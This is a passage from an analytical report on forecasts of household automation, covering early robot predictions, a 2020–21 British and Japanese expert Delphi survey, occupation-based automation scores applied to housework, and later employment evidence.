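The format of these lists also contributes to their optimism. A prediction that something will happen by 2000 can fail only if it happens later or never, so a list of such predictions can't show that a forecaster was too cautious. A list of "no earlier than" predictions like Brooks's has the opposite problem, because it can't show that a forecaster was too optimistic.

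Some forecasts outside robotics were clearly too cautious. Bauman points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future* that the RAND study expected a world population of about 8 billion in 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. The economist John Kay thinks an observer in 1966 who extended past trends would have overestimated change almost everywhere except in electronics, where they would have underestimated it. He suggests that electronics has misled people about how fast everything else is changing.

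Predictions about screens, computers and communication seem to have held up better than predictions about automated housework. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* (2022) finds that a 1960s film about the 21st-century house was right about large flat screens but wrong about the automated kitchen and the 30-hour working week. Three of the four forecasts that Albright's judges rated highest were about computers and communication. A household robot needs arms, hands and batteries as well as a computer, and progress in computers doesn't guarantee progress in the rest.

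Brooks first suggested the robot vacuum cleaner in a laboratory memo in the 1980s, as an example of what simple robots without elaborate internal models might do. He was right about the product, but the idea was unpopular at first. When he submitted the memo as a conference paper, one reviewer called it an "extended, wandering complaint".

### Why general household robots were late

In the 1960s and 1970s, robots could barely cross a room. *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, a history of mobile robots, describes a Stanford University cart that needed five hours to find its way through 30 metres of obstacles in 1980, four years after Able Mabel was due. By 1990, robots with about ten times as much computing power could map a floor in two dimensions quite reliably. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need much more than that, because it stays on one level and can bump into a chair leg or miss a patch without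 doing any harm.

Most other chores involve picking things up. Thring had built a working model of a table-clearing machine by 1962. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1962 – Table-Clearing Robot*, a photoelectric "eye" found a mug, a hand with pressure sensors gripped it, and a turntable moved it out of the way. This works for a mug that stands by itself, but on a family's table the mug may be half full or behind a jug, and the machine has to distinguish it from things that should stay, such as the newspaper beside it.

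Soft objects are harder still, because a towel has a different shape every time someone drops it. TTP's *Robots as domestic servants*, a blog post by a technology consultancy, describes the PR2, a research robot from 2010 that could fold towels. It made many mistakes and cost $400,000, at least 200 times as much as the robots that South Korea had planned for ordinary homes. TTP says that over a decade the time to fold a towel fell from 25 minutes to one, which is impressive progress but still slower than a person. (AI researchers have made their own forecasts about laundry, which are the subject of a later section.)

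Even a small error rate is a serious problem in a home. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 pick-ups and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time. It will clear the whole table without a mistake only about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). At 99.9% per pick-up, it will still make a mistake about once every 50 meals. If a mistake could mean a broken glass near a toddler, and not just a dropped fork, someone has to stay in the room, and the robot saves much less time than its success rate suggests.

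Forecasters were also too early about factories, where engineers can remove the clutter and train the staff, so the difficulty of working in homes can't explain all of the delay. Baudin quotes a forecast from an old Delphi survey that a central computer would be running complete, fully automated manufacturing plants by 1985. Forecasters seem to have erred partly because people tend to underestimate how long it takes to turn a working principle into a dependable machine.

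People also may not want what engineers can build. Kay's example is the automated grocery store, which was technically feasible but unpopular. Even if a robot cooks well, a household might reject it because it is noisy, takes up half the kitchen or does a job that someone enjoys.

Demonstrations have made all of these problems easy to miss. Able Mabel was a television prop. Cyberneticzoo's *1966 – Able Mabel* explains that a hidden operator apparently moved its arms, and that the film ran backwards to make the robot seem to plug itself in accurately. Brooks complains that the "homes" in recent films of humanoid robots are "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them. Such a film can accurately show what the robot did that day, but forecasting housework also requires knowing how many attempts the robot made, whether anyone was helping it, and how it performs in a house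 its engineers have never seen.

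## The British and Japanese expert panel of 2020–21

Most of the forecasters in the last section predicted when robots would arrive, but few said how much housework the robots would do. Between September 2020 and June 2021, Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 household tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the share of people's time on it that machines could take over within five and ten years. The estimates averaged 27% for five years and 39% for ten, and the five-year period has now ended.

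### How the survey worked

The researchers looked for experts in the media, on lists of conference speakers and through their own contacts, and asked the people they found to suggest others. They defined "AI expert" broadly enough to include investors and marketers as well as engineers. They aimed for similar numbers of women and men, and of people from universities, business, and corporate research and development (R&D). Of the 285 experts they identified, 65 took part. Of these, 29 were in the UK and 36 in Japan, according to the published dataset, *Domestic Artificial Intelligence Delphi Survey, 2020-2021* (Hertog, Nagase and colleagues, 2022).

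The panel was a three-round Delphi survey. In the first round, three British and seven Japanese experts commented on draft questions and a draft list of tasks that the researchers had built from categories in the two countries' time-use surveys. The final list had 12 kinds of housework and 5 kinds of care.

In the second round, every expert filled in an online questionnaire that described each task and gave the time women and men currently spent on it. The experts moved a slider from 0 to 100 to answer "what percentage of the time that currently goes into this task can be automated?", once for five years ahead and once for ten. They also estimated what the automation would cost a household per year. The researchers defined automation broadly, as any use of AI technology, and told the experts to consider technical feasibility alone.

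The researchers then asked the experts who had given the lowest and highest estimates for each task to explain them, and received 63 explanations. In the third round, the experts saw a statistical summary of everyone's answers and the anonymous explanations, and 57 of the 65 revised at least one estimate. The spread of the ten-year answers, measured by standard deviation, fell from 27.9 to 23.9 points, or about 14%, so most of the disagreement remained.

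### What the experts predicted

The table lists the tasks from most to least automatable in ten years.

| Task | Type | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Standard deviation, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | Housework | 45% | 59% | 23 |
| Using services | Housework | 37% | 52% | 20 |
| Other shopping | Housework | 39% | 50% | 23 |
| Dishwashing | Housework | 33% | 47% | 26 |
| Household cleaning | Housework | 34% | 46% | 23 |
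| Cooking | Housework | 32% | 46% | 23 |
| Ironing and folding | Housework | 31% | 44% | 26 |
| Laundry | Housework | 29% | 43% | 24 |
| Gardening | Housework | 27% | 40% | 22 |
| Teaching a child | Care | 27% | 40% | 22 |
| Household and car maintenance | Housework | 25% | 36% | 22 |
| Caring for an adult | Care | 24% | 35% | 18 |
| Pet care | Housework | 21% | 32% | 19 |
| Making and mending clothes | Housework | 22% | 29% | 25 |
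| Escorting a child outside the home | Care | 14% | 24% | 15 |
| Interacting with a child | Care | 15% | 22% | 18 |
| Physical childcare | Care | 12% | 21% | 13 |

The ten-year average is 44% for housework and 28% for care. The five-year figures in the table average 31% and 18%.

The gap between housework and care comes mostly from three childcare tasks. Physical childcare, interacting with a child and escorting a child average 22%, while teaching a child and caring for an adult average 37%, close to the figure for all tasks. Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn policymakers that the potential for automation is weaker in care, "especially adult care". That warning doesn't fit their own table very well, because their experts thought caring for an adult was easier to automate than pet care.

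The experts' figure for teaching a child may be high partly because they answered during the pandemic, when many schools had moved lessons online. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that in the UK this home schooling turned many carers, especially women, into unpaid teaching assistants and IT support. If so, a technology that automates part of the teaching can still leave a parent with more to do.

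Individual experts' estimates also varied widely around the averages. Across all 17 tasks, the most optimistic expert thought 72% of the time could be automated within ten years, and the most pessimistic thought 9%. Someone who does three hours of unpaid work a day would save over two hours by the first estimate and about a quarter of an hour by the second, assuming the machines need no attention.

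### What the 39% refers to

The 39% is an average share of time per task. It doesn't mean that 39% of the experts expected automation, or that machines will do 39% of the tasks completely and none of the others. The second misreading is common. It appears in the Fox Business headline *About 40% of domestic tasks could be automated in a decade*, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues use similar wording in their own discussion. But the experts didn't think that machines could fully take over any of the 17 tasks. Even for grocery shopping, they expected, on average, that people would still do about 40% of the work.

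Nihon University's *Data and Methods*, which describes the project's later simulations, calls the same figures probabilities of automation, but a probability would be a different forecast. If machines can do 46% of the work of cooking, people might still have to shop, chop and serve, whereas a 46% chance that machines will do all of it means that people will probably go on cooking as before.

The average also gives every task the same weight. Making and mending clothes, which few people in rich countries now spend much time on, counts as much as cooking. According to the University of Oxford's press release for the study, *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated*, machines could take over "four in ten hours" of unpaid work, but that would follow only if people divided their time equally among the 17 tasks.

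A better estimate weights each type of work by the time a person spends on it:

*share of time = (share of time on housework × 44%) + (share of time on care × 28%)*

Care makes up 5 of the 17 tasks, so it has a weight of 29% in the published average. For a person who spends half of their unpaid time on care, the average would be ½ × 44% (housework) + ½ × 28% (care) = 36%. Many parents of small children probably divide their time roughly this way, since BLS found that they spend 2.3 hours a day on childcare. Care is only about a fifth of the average American adult's unpaid work, so the average for that person would be 41%.

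Equal weighting makes little difference for the average adult, but it overstates how much work could be automated for people who do a lot of care. The formula still treats all care alike, and a parent who splits the time between physical childcare and cooking would have only 33% of it automated.

The press release also presents the experts' feasibility estimates as a prediction about behaviour. It says they predicted that time spent on grocery shopping "would fall by nearly 60%" in ten years.

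### Whether the experts judged feasibility alone

Many of the experts apparently didn't follow the instruction to consider only technical feasibility. When they explained why care was hard to automate, most of their reasons were not technical. They worried about children's development and privacy, and about whether parents would hand a child over to a machine. One called this "the very last thing society will ever accept". Some mentioned what the child would want, but none mentioned what an elderly person would want.

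The estimates for care therefore probably mix what machines could do with what people would tolerate. If experts lowered their answers for childcare because they disliked the idea of automating it, the technically feasible share is higher than 21%, and part of the gap between housework and care comes from lower acceptance of automated care.

This causes a problem for the Nihon University calculation, which multiplies the experts' estimates by the share of people who would consider using the technology. If the experts had already lowered their estimates because they expected people to object, the calculation counts that reluctance twice. Suppose machines could do 40% of a task and half of households would accept them. The calculation should then give 20%. But if the experts had already lowered their estimate from 40% to 20%, halving it again gives 10%.

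One expert defended taking demand into account, arguing that companies develop the products they think people will use. This seems right for a forecast. What will be technically possible in ten years depends partly on what engineers are paid to work on now, so an expert who expects no market for a childcare robot has a good reason to expect slow progress. The instruction to ignore demand would make more sense for a question about machines that already exist.

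Another expert thought that most manual tasks could be automated in a suitably designed environment, and that the main obstacle was cost. On this view, the answer depends on whether forecasters assume that a household can rebuild its kitchen around the robot. The question didn't specify this, so two experts with the same beliefs about robots could have given very different estimates.

### Differences by country, sex and profession

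British experts were more optimistic than Japanese ones. Their estimates averaged 42% for ten years ahead, against 36% in Japan, and 32% for five years ahead, against 24%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write in their conclusions that the British ten-year estimates were on average 33% higher, but 42 is only about 17% higher than 36. They seem to have given the five-year difference as the ten-year one, since 32 is 33% higher than 24.

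Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain the difference by how people in the two countries talk about technology. In Britain, fear of machines replacing workers goes back to the Luddites and has returned with each recession. In post-war Japan, new industrial technology came with more secure jobs and higher wages, at least for men. In surveys from 2017 and 2019, 63% of British respondents agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, compared with 23% of Japanese respondents, although the answer scales differed slightly. If British experts grow up thinking of machines as replacements for labour, they may expect machines to replace more of the work done at home.

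The results by sex make this explanation less convincing.

| Average estimate | British women | British men | Japanese women | Japanese men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 28.1% | 34.1% | 26.3% | 22.2% |
| Within 10 years | 38.0% | 45.6% | 37.5% | 35.3% |

British and Japanese women gave almost the same ten-year estimates, while the men's estimates differed by 10 points. If a national way of talking about technology caused the gap between the countries, it would presumably have influenced women too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer this interpretation only tentatively, and they found no obvious difference in how British and Japanese experts explained their answers.

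The authors suggest a separate explanation for the male experts in Japan, who may leave most chores to their wives and so see little demand for expensive machines. Only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any domestic work in 2016, compared with 88% of men in the UK in 2014–15, and some of the male experts in Japan did cite low demand and high cost. Women with expert careers in Japan have probably struggled to combine them with housework, and may expect people to pay for help. One female expert noted that households already buy top-of-the-range vacuum cleaners and rice cookers.

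This explanation is plausible, but it gets little support from the result because it could have explained the opposite result just as easily. If Japanese men had given a higher estimate, the reason could have been that men who had never done the ironing didn't know how fiddly housework is and thought a robot could easily do it.

The ten-year averages were 42% for business experts, 40% for academics and 35% for R&D experts. Business experts disproportionately chose exactly 50%, which may mean they didn't know. Most academics' answers were below 40%, but a minority were above 90%. The R&D answers formed a smooth bell curve, and R&D experts were the most likely to give confident technical reasons. If people who build these systems know the most about what can go wrong, 35% may be a better forecast than the panel's average of 39%. But R&D experts in Japan were also much less optimistic than those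 in Britain, so the effect of profession is hard to separate from that of country.

### How much 65 people can show

Dividing the experts by two countries, two sexes and three professions gives 12 groups, with between five and six people in each on average, so one expert with unusually high estimates could move a group's average by several points.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the difference between British men and women statistically significant. But the standard deviations they publish for these groups, around 25 points, seem to describe the spread of individual answers. If the significance test also treated each expert's 17 answers as separate observations, it overstated the evidence. Someone who is optimistic about robots that cook is probably optimistic about robots that clean, so 17 answers from one person provide much less evidence than one answer each from 17 people.

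The published range allows a rough check of whether the gaps between groups could be due to chance. Experts' personal averages ran from 9% to 72%, which in a group of 65 suggests a standard deviation of about 13 points. With about 15 British men and 15 British women, chance alone would often produce a gap of 5 points between them, and the observed gap was 7.5. For the two countries, with 29 and 36 experts, the typical chance gap would be about 3 points, and the observed ten-year gap was 6, so the country difference is borderline. The 2-point gap between Japanese women and men could easily be due to chance.

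The differences could also have come from how the researchers recruited the experts. They didn't draw a random sample, and over three-quarters of the people on their list never took part. Japanese participants received a small payment, while British participants received none. The response rate was higher in Japan. If the Britons who took part unpaid were unusually keen on household technology, the British average would be too high for reasons unrelated to culture. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small and unrepresentative to generalize to all AI experts, and that other factors such as age could explain the differences.

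In the press release, Nobuko Nagase, a co-author of the study, says Japan may neglect research on domestic automation because most AI experts there are male and male experts expect less from it. A gap of 2 points in a panel of this size is weak evidence that the shortage of women is delaying household robots, though Japan may well need more women in AI.

### The argument that forecasts depend on social position

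Besides producing a forecast, Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that any forecast depends on which experts the researcher asks. Frey and Osborne's forecast for paid jobs had relied on machine learning researchers to judge which occupations a computer could do, and later studies reused those judgments as if they were facts. Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider this a mistake, because experts learn what is possible from their own work and lives, which differ. An academic sees new methods succeed in the laboratory, an engineer in a company sees products fail, and a woman who does most of the housework knows things about it that her husband doesn't. A study should therefore report who its experts were.

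They add that forecasts can change what happens. Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate influenced how governments and investors spent money, whether or not it proves accurate. If only one kind of expert makes the forecasts, the money may go to the problems those experts notice.

The practical advice seems sound, and the researchers followed it by publishing each expert's background and answers. The evidence that social position shapes forecasts is weaker. On the rough figures above, country would account for only about 5% of the variation in experts' personal averages. People of the same nationality, sex and profession must have disagreed a great deal. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also expected to find social differences. In a conference abstract from July 2021, soon after the survey closed, they described expert views as "necessarily subjective". The experts could be divided in several ways, so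 some gaps were likely to appear by chance.

A believer in technical forecasting could also reply that disagreement doesn't make the question subjective. A machine either will or won't be able to do a third of the cooking in 2026, and if British and Japanese men disagree, at least one group is further from the truth. The authors' best answer is probably the one their own expert gave, that future feasibility depends on what people want and fund. But that is a reason to ask about demand separately, so that readers can tell how much of the disagreement is about what robots will be able to do.

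### Scoring the five-year forecasts

The five-year forecasts fell due between September 2025 and June 2026. Nihon University dates the two sets of forecasts to 2026 and 2031.

The most direct test of the panel's forecast would be to put the machines and software that existed by mid-2026 in ordinary homes and measure how much of the work people had been doing they could do. For a household that spends 60 minutes a day cooking, the forecast implies that machines could take over about 20 minutes. Later sections report such tests of robots, and evidence on AI assistants for shopping.

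Even with good tests, the forecasts will be hard to score because the researchers didn't ask what machines could already do in 2020. From a starting level of zero, the estimates rise by 27 points in the first five years and by only 12 in the next five, so progress would be more than twice as fast before 2026 as after it. It seems more likely that many experts thought machines could already do part of the work. If the first five years also added 12 points, the starting level would have been about 15%.

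Whether the forecast of 33% for dishwashing was correct depends on whether ordinary dishwashers count as automation. Only 25% of Japanese households owned a dishwasher in 2014, and 41% of British households did in 2011, so decades-old technology could have done a large part of the dishwashing that people did themselves in 2020. Someone who counts ordinary dishwashers could say that the forecast was already correct when the experts made it. But the instructions tied automation to the use of AI, and someone who counts only new AI systems would need a robot that clears the table or loads the dishwasher.

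Existing time diaries cover thousands of people, but they are a poor test of the panel's forecast of what machines could do, because they record only what people did. If machines could do 27% of unpaid work and 5% of households used them fully, average time spent on unpaid work would fall by about 1.4%, or 2.4 minutes out of three hours. A survey of a few thousand people could easily miss a change that small. There might be no change at all if the machines were too expensive to buy, even if the forecast was right. A large fall wouldn't prove the forecast right either, since people might have ordered more takeaways or cleaned less often.

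Time-use diaries can test the stronger claim that housework time would fall by as much as the experts thought feasible. American women averaged 2.38 hours a day of household activities in 2025, according to BLS. This category excludes shopping, and the panel's estimates of how much of the remaining housework could be automated within five years average 28%. If every home had automated that much since 2020, women would have to have spent about 3.3 hours a day on these activities in 2020 to reach the 2025 figure. That fall of nearly an hour a day in five years would be more than four times as fast as the fall in American women's core housework between 1965 and 2010.

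Changes in the American diaries tend to be much slower. *The gender gap in household work narrowed more among married adults* (Ponce, 2026) reports that, in the official data, the gap between the time married women and men spent on household activities shrank by 15 minutes a day between 2003–07 and 2021–25. This doesn't show whether machines had any effect, and pooling 2021 to 2025 hides any change within the forecast period. A proper check would compare 2025 with 2019, because people spent unusual amounts of time at home in 2020 and 2021. BLS has no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025 because of the federal government shutdown, although the survey has historically shown little seasonal variation.

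The British diaries cover the right years but lack a good starting point. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published data for 2025 and 2026 on 22 October 2026. The series began in March 2020, and the ONS's *Online Time Use Survey, 2020-2025* covered only Great Britain until March 2021. ONS reported that adults' free time fell from 4 hours 17 minutes a day in autumn 2020 to 3 hours 39 minutes in autumn 2023, which suggests how unusual the early pandemic days were. A researcher could start instead from the 2014–15 survey whose figures the British experts saw, but that was a different survey, so part of any change could come from the method.

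Japan's official survey should eventually give the closest match because it runs every five years, most recently in 2021 and 2026. According to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *令和８年社会生活基本調査の概要（案）及び前回調査からの主な変更点*, an outline of the 2026 round, participants were to keep diaries for two consecutive days between 17 and 25 October. About 183,000 people were to choose their activities from a set list, and another 11,000 were to have theirs coded afterwards in more detail. The bureau plans to publish the main results by the end of September 2027 and the detailed results by the end of that year.

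The detailed results would be more useful for comparing single tasks, but a change of categories affects them most. The Statistics Bureau of Japan explains in its newsletter, *統計調査ニュース* (2026), that it redesigned the activity categories to allow comparison with United Nations and European guidelines. Some apparent changes since 2021 may therefore come from the new categories, or from the pandemic, during which the 2021 diaries were kept.

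Diaries would be much more informative if the surveys also recorded which machines each household used, as the Australian survey of 1997 did for appliances. If families cut their cooking time by 30% after getting a kitchen robot, and ate the same meals at home, that would show that automating at least 30% of the work is feasible. If they saved no time, that would not refute a claim of feasibility, because they might have used the robot badly or cooked more.

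Once someone has measured the feasible share for 2026, readers can also use the published answers to check which experts were closest. If the share is around 20% across the 17 tasks, the Japanese men will have given the best five-year forecast of the four groups.

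## Applying automation scores for paid jobs to household tasks

Under the third-party criterion, every household task should have a paid equivalent, and researchers have already scored hundreds of paid jobs for how easily machines could do them. Hertog and colleagues applied the scores for cooks, cleaners, childminders and other workers to time diaries from Britain and Japan, and concluded that automation could save 50–60% of the time people spend on unpaid work. The 65-expert panel, which considered household tasks directly, estimated an average saving of 39% ten years ahead.

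The higher figure is based on automation scores designed for paid jobs. Most of its problems come from how researchers produced those scores or how they applied them to household tasks.

### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

The best-known scores come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation and rates the skills it needs. They matched it to employment statistics, which gave them 702 occupations.

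Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to hand-label the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, count 37 ones among the 70.

To score the rest, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET ratings to represent what machines find hard. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creativity, and the other four ratings (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others) stood for social intelligence. A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings relate to the labels. It then computed a number *f* for every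 occupation and converted it into a probability:

*probability of automation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))*

If an occupation's ratings resemble those of the jobs labelled 1, *f* is high. An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called any occupation at 70% or above "high risk", and these occupations employed 47% of American workers. The 70% cutoff is arbitrary. Coelli and Borland calculate that a cutoff of 50% would have put 64% of workers in the high-risk group, and a cutoff of 90% would have put 31% there.

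Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations, and it predicted the labels of the other half well. This shows that the labels fit the nine ratings consistently, but not that the labels were right. Some of the model's predictions also contradicted the labels. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, Frey and Osborne labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation.

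For housework, the most serious problem is how the model treats dexterity. Frey and Osborne write that homes are hard for robots because they are cluttered and full of irregular objects, and they didn't expect engineers to fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two. But Coelli and Borland found that jobs needing more manual dexterity got higher automation scores. In Frey and Osborne's data, the manual dexterity rating averages 36 in high-risk jobs and 22 in low-risk ones. Manual jobs tend to need less originality and persuasion, and the model seems to have given those traits much more weight than dexterity. Since cooking, cleaning and laundry consist largely of handling irregular objects, their scores are probably too high.

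### Later scores for Japan and England

Hertog and colleagues also used two later sets of scores. The Nomura Research Institute applied Frey and Osborne's method to 601 Japanese occupations. The British Office for National Statistics (ONS) scored 369 occupations in England with a task-based method from the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who had objected that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Their method estimates how the tasks workers report in an international survey relate to Frey and Osborne's scores, and calculates a new score for each worker.

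Task-based estimates of jobs at high risk are much lower, at 9% in the United States and 7.4% in England. These low figures may mostly reflect the data used. Coelli and Borland point out that the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which blurs the differences between jobs. A model that distinguishes poorly between jobs gives most of them a score near the middle, so few reach the 70% threshold for high risk.

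Frey and Osborne gave childcare workers an automation score of 0.084, but the English score is 0.558. The English scores start from Frey and Osborne's, so the increase doesn't come from new evidence that machines can look after children. Blurring seems a much better explanation. The English scores that Hertog and colleagues use all lie between 0.486 (gardening) and 0.692 (dishwashing).

### From 19 household tasks to a 50–60% saving

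Statisticians who put a money value on housework often look up what a specialist would earn for doing it. Hertog and colleagues followed the same procedure but replaced the wage with an automation score. They matched 19 household tasks to paid occupations, and averaged the scores where a task matched several. Cooking, for example, got the average for cooks, bakers and pastry chefs. They then took the weekday diaries of 7,147 people aged 20 to 59 and calculated:

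*remaining time = current time × (1 − score)*

The table applies this to a person who spends one hour a day on cooking and one on physical childcare.

| | Frey and Osborne | Japanese scores | English scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, score | 0.800 | 0.458 | 0.617 |
| Cooking, minutes left | 12.0 | 32.5 | 23.0 |
| Childcare, score | 0.084 | 0.003 | 0.558 |
| Childcare, minutes left | 55.0 | 59.8 | 26.5 |
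| Minutes saved out of 120 | 53.0 | 27.7 | 70.5 |

This person would save 44%, 23% or 59% of the two hours, depending on the scores. The Japanese score implies that machines could save a parent about 11 seconds in an hour of childcare, while the English score implies more than half an hour.

When Hertog and colleagues added up all 19 tasks, these differences largely disappeared. All three sets of scores gave a time saving of roughly 50–60%, in both countries and for both women and men. The totals agree mainly because differences on individual tasks cancel out, so the three studies don't confirm each other. For someone who spends an hour on cooking and an hour on cleaning, Frey and Osborne's scores imply that machines could save 48 minutes of the cooking and 40 of the cleaning, while the Japanese scores imply 27 and 60. Both totals come to about 87 minutes, although the scores rank the two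 tasks in opposite order. The three sets of scores also aren't independent, since the Japanese and English versions both build on Frey and Osborne's work.

| Household task | Paid jobs used | Frey and Osborne | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Janitors and cleaners | 0.660 | 0.995 | 0.681 |
| Laundry and ironing | Launderers, dry cleaners, pressers | 0.760 | 0.889 | 0.662 |
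| Gardening | Gardeners, groundskeepers | 0.760 | 0.362 | 0.486 |
| Pet care | Animal caretakers, groomers and others | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.525 |
| Shopping | Janitors, cleaners and maids | 0.660 | 0.827 | 0.681 |
| Household management | Janitors, cleaners and maids | 0.660 | 0.827 | 0.681 |
| Caring for an adult | Care aides, home helpers and others | 0.520 | 0.060 | 0.538 |

The American and Japanese scores come from the same method, so Hertog and colleagues attribute the gaps between them to how the two countries' databases describe jobs. If they are right, differences in description can change a score greatly. The score for looking after an adult falls from 52% to 6%, even though frail people in both countries need much the same help with washing and dressing.

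### Probabilities treated as shares of time

Frey and Osborne's 0.800 for cooking is the probability that machines will be able to do the whole job. Hertog and colleagues read it as the share of cooking time that machines could save. They acknowledge the difference, but argue that the two measures converge over many activities as long as no single activity dominates. If someone spends an hour on each of ten tasks, and each task has a 60% chance of full automation, machines will take over six tasks on average, saving 60% of the ten hours.

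This works for the average, but the actual result will be close to 60% only if the tasks succeed or fail more or less independently, which they probably won't. Cooking, cleaning and laundry all need reliable robot hands. If engineers fail to build them, robots will be bad at all three tasks, and if they succeed, all three may become possible within a few years. In the extreme case, an average saving of 60% could mean a 60% chance that machines can do nearly all the housework and a 40% chance that they can do hardly any more than now. A government planning ten years ahead should treat that very differently from a near-certain saving of 60%.

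The argument also fails for single tasks and for people who spend most of their day on one. The parent of a newborn, for example, mainly does physical childcare, so an average across all ten tasks doesn't apply to them.

Reading Frey and Osborne's probabilities as shares of time also causes an error in the other direction. It leaves out partial automation, so the estimated saving is too low. Frey and Osborne labelled a job 0 unless machines could do all of it. A kitchen machine that did 80% of a cook's work would leave the label at 0, although it would save a household a great deal of time. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

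### Household tasks with no matching job

Four of the 19 tasks (shopping, using services, household management and other housework) have no obvious specialist, so they got the scores of janitors, cleaners and maids. This makes little sense for automation. Cleaning a bathroom requires moving around, reaching behind things and scrubbing, while renewing the car insurance requires only reading and typing, so software could learn to renew insurance perfectly without making any progress on cleaning. Using cleaners as the match is reasonable for valuing housework in money, because a household that wanted someone to do its shopping might well pay a housekeeper's wage.

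The matching also hides differences within childcare. Physical care, teaching, interacting with a child and accompanying a child all got the score for childcare workers, even though the expert panel thought machines could do 40% of the teaching in ten years but only 21% of the physical care. Escorting a child somewhere got 0.775 using Frey and Osborne's scores because it was matched with taxi drivers as well as cleaners and maids. A driverless car could replace the driver, but a young child would still need someone to get her ready and take her into school.

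### Homes compared with workplaces

Hertog and colleagues warn that their scores may be too high for homes, because households have fewer economies of scale than businesses. As a rough illustration, a $20,000 machine that lasts five years costs about $11 a day. A restaurant that uses it to save six hours of washing up a day pays under $2 for each hour saved, while a family that uses it to save half an hour a day pays about $22. Many families would be better off washing up by hand, even though the machine can do the same work in a home as in a restaurant.

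The scores concern feasibility, while cost affects adoption, but workplaces differ from homes in feasibility as well. When Frey and Osborne labelled jobs, they allowed for "task simplification", which means changing the work until a machine can do it. They note that warehouses, hospitals and supermarkets already have wide, flat floors for things on wheels, and that one warehouse company solved navigation by sticking bar codes on the floor. A hotel could similarly furnish 200 rooms so that the same robot can clean them all. Few families would choose their furniture that way, so a score for paid cleaners may be based on buildings that are easier for a robot to clean than a family's home.

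The scores also start from the equipment a trade already uses and estimate how much further automation could go, but the diaries don't record which appliances each household has. Hertog and colleagues count both main and secondary activities, so the cooking time they count as saved can overlap with supervision that a parent still has to do.

### How the scores have fared against employment

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that high-risk jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", so their forecast runs until about 2033. They said they did not try to estimate how many jobs machines would replace. A rise in employment in high-risk jobs can't refute their forecast, because demand for a service can grow faster than machines replace workers. But if their scores rank jobs accurately by risk, employment in those jobs should have grown more slowly than in others.

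Automation scores for paid jobs have somewhat predicted which jobs would grow more slowly. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* found that across 21 countries, employment grew by 6% over about a decade in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones. In the United States, Coelli and Borland found that high-risk jobs grew by about 7% between 2013 and 2018, while other jobs grew by 11%. The scores explained only about 2% of the variation in job growth. They explained almost no additional variation once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether a job was routine and whether it was manual, a simpler distinction that economists had used for years.

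Automation risk scores have a similarly weak relationship with job losses over longer periods. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports a correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss from 2013 to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest risk scores, rose by 16%.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) looked at 70 American occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in occupations at high risk of automation and 6% in those at medium risk, and rose by 8% in those at low risk. These averages count each occupation equally however many people work in it, so a small occupation can change them a lot. Without fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131%, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6%. In slides on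 the same study, Broady gives the low-risk increase as only 1.9%.

Two of the 70 occupations, maids and dishwashers, closely match household chores. Employment in both fell by 8%, which is consistent with the forecast, but wages rose by 35% for maids and 36% for dishwashers, much more than the average for any risk group. A shortage of workers seems a more likely cause than automation, because employers who are replacing staff with machines don't usually have to raise wages that fast. The pandemic also disrupted hotels and restaurants in this period.

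Frey and Osborne's model gave personal care aides a high risk of automation, yet their number grew from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018, according to Coelli and Borland. PHI (2025), an American organization that studies care work, reports that the whole direct care workforce grew from nearly 3.5 million in 2014 to nearly 5.4 million in 2024. An ageing population explains much of this growth, so the growth doesn't prove that machines can't do the work. Still, the employment record gives no reason to trust the aides' score, which is part of the 0.520 that Hertog and colleagues use for care of an adult.

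### Exposure indices for language models

Since 2023, most new indices have measured only how far a language model could help with a job. The best known comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it, with no loss of quality. In the index's middle version, a task counts fully if the model alone is enough, and half if someone would first have to build extra software. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which two need only the model and four need extra software, scores (2 + ½ × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

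Physical jobs score very low on this index. CareerFitter's careers page *Home Health Aides and Personal Care Aides* lists a score of 0.08 for home care aides, compared with 0.36 for the median job. It also lists a 2025 International Labour Organization index that rates these aides "not exposed".

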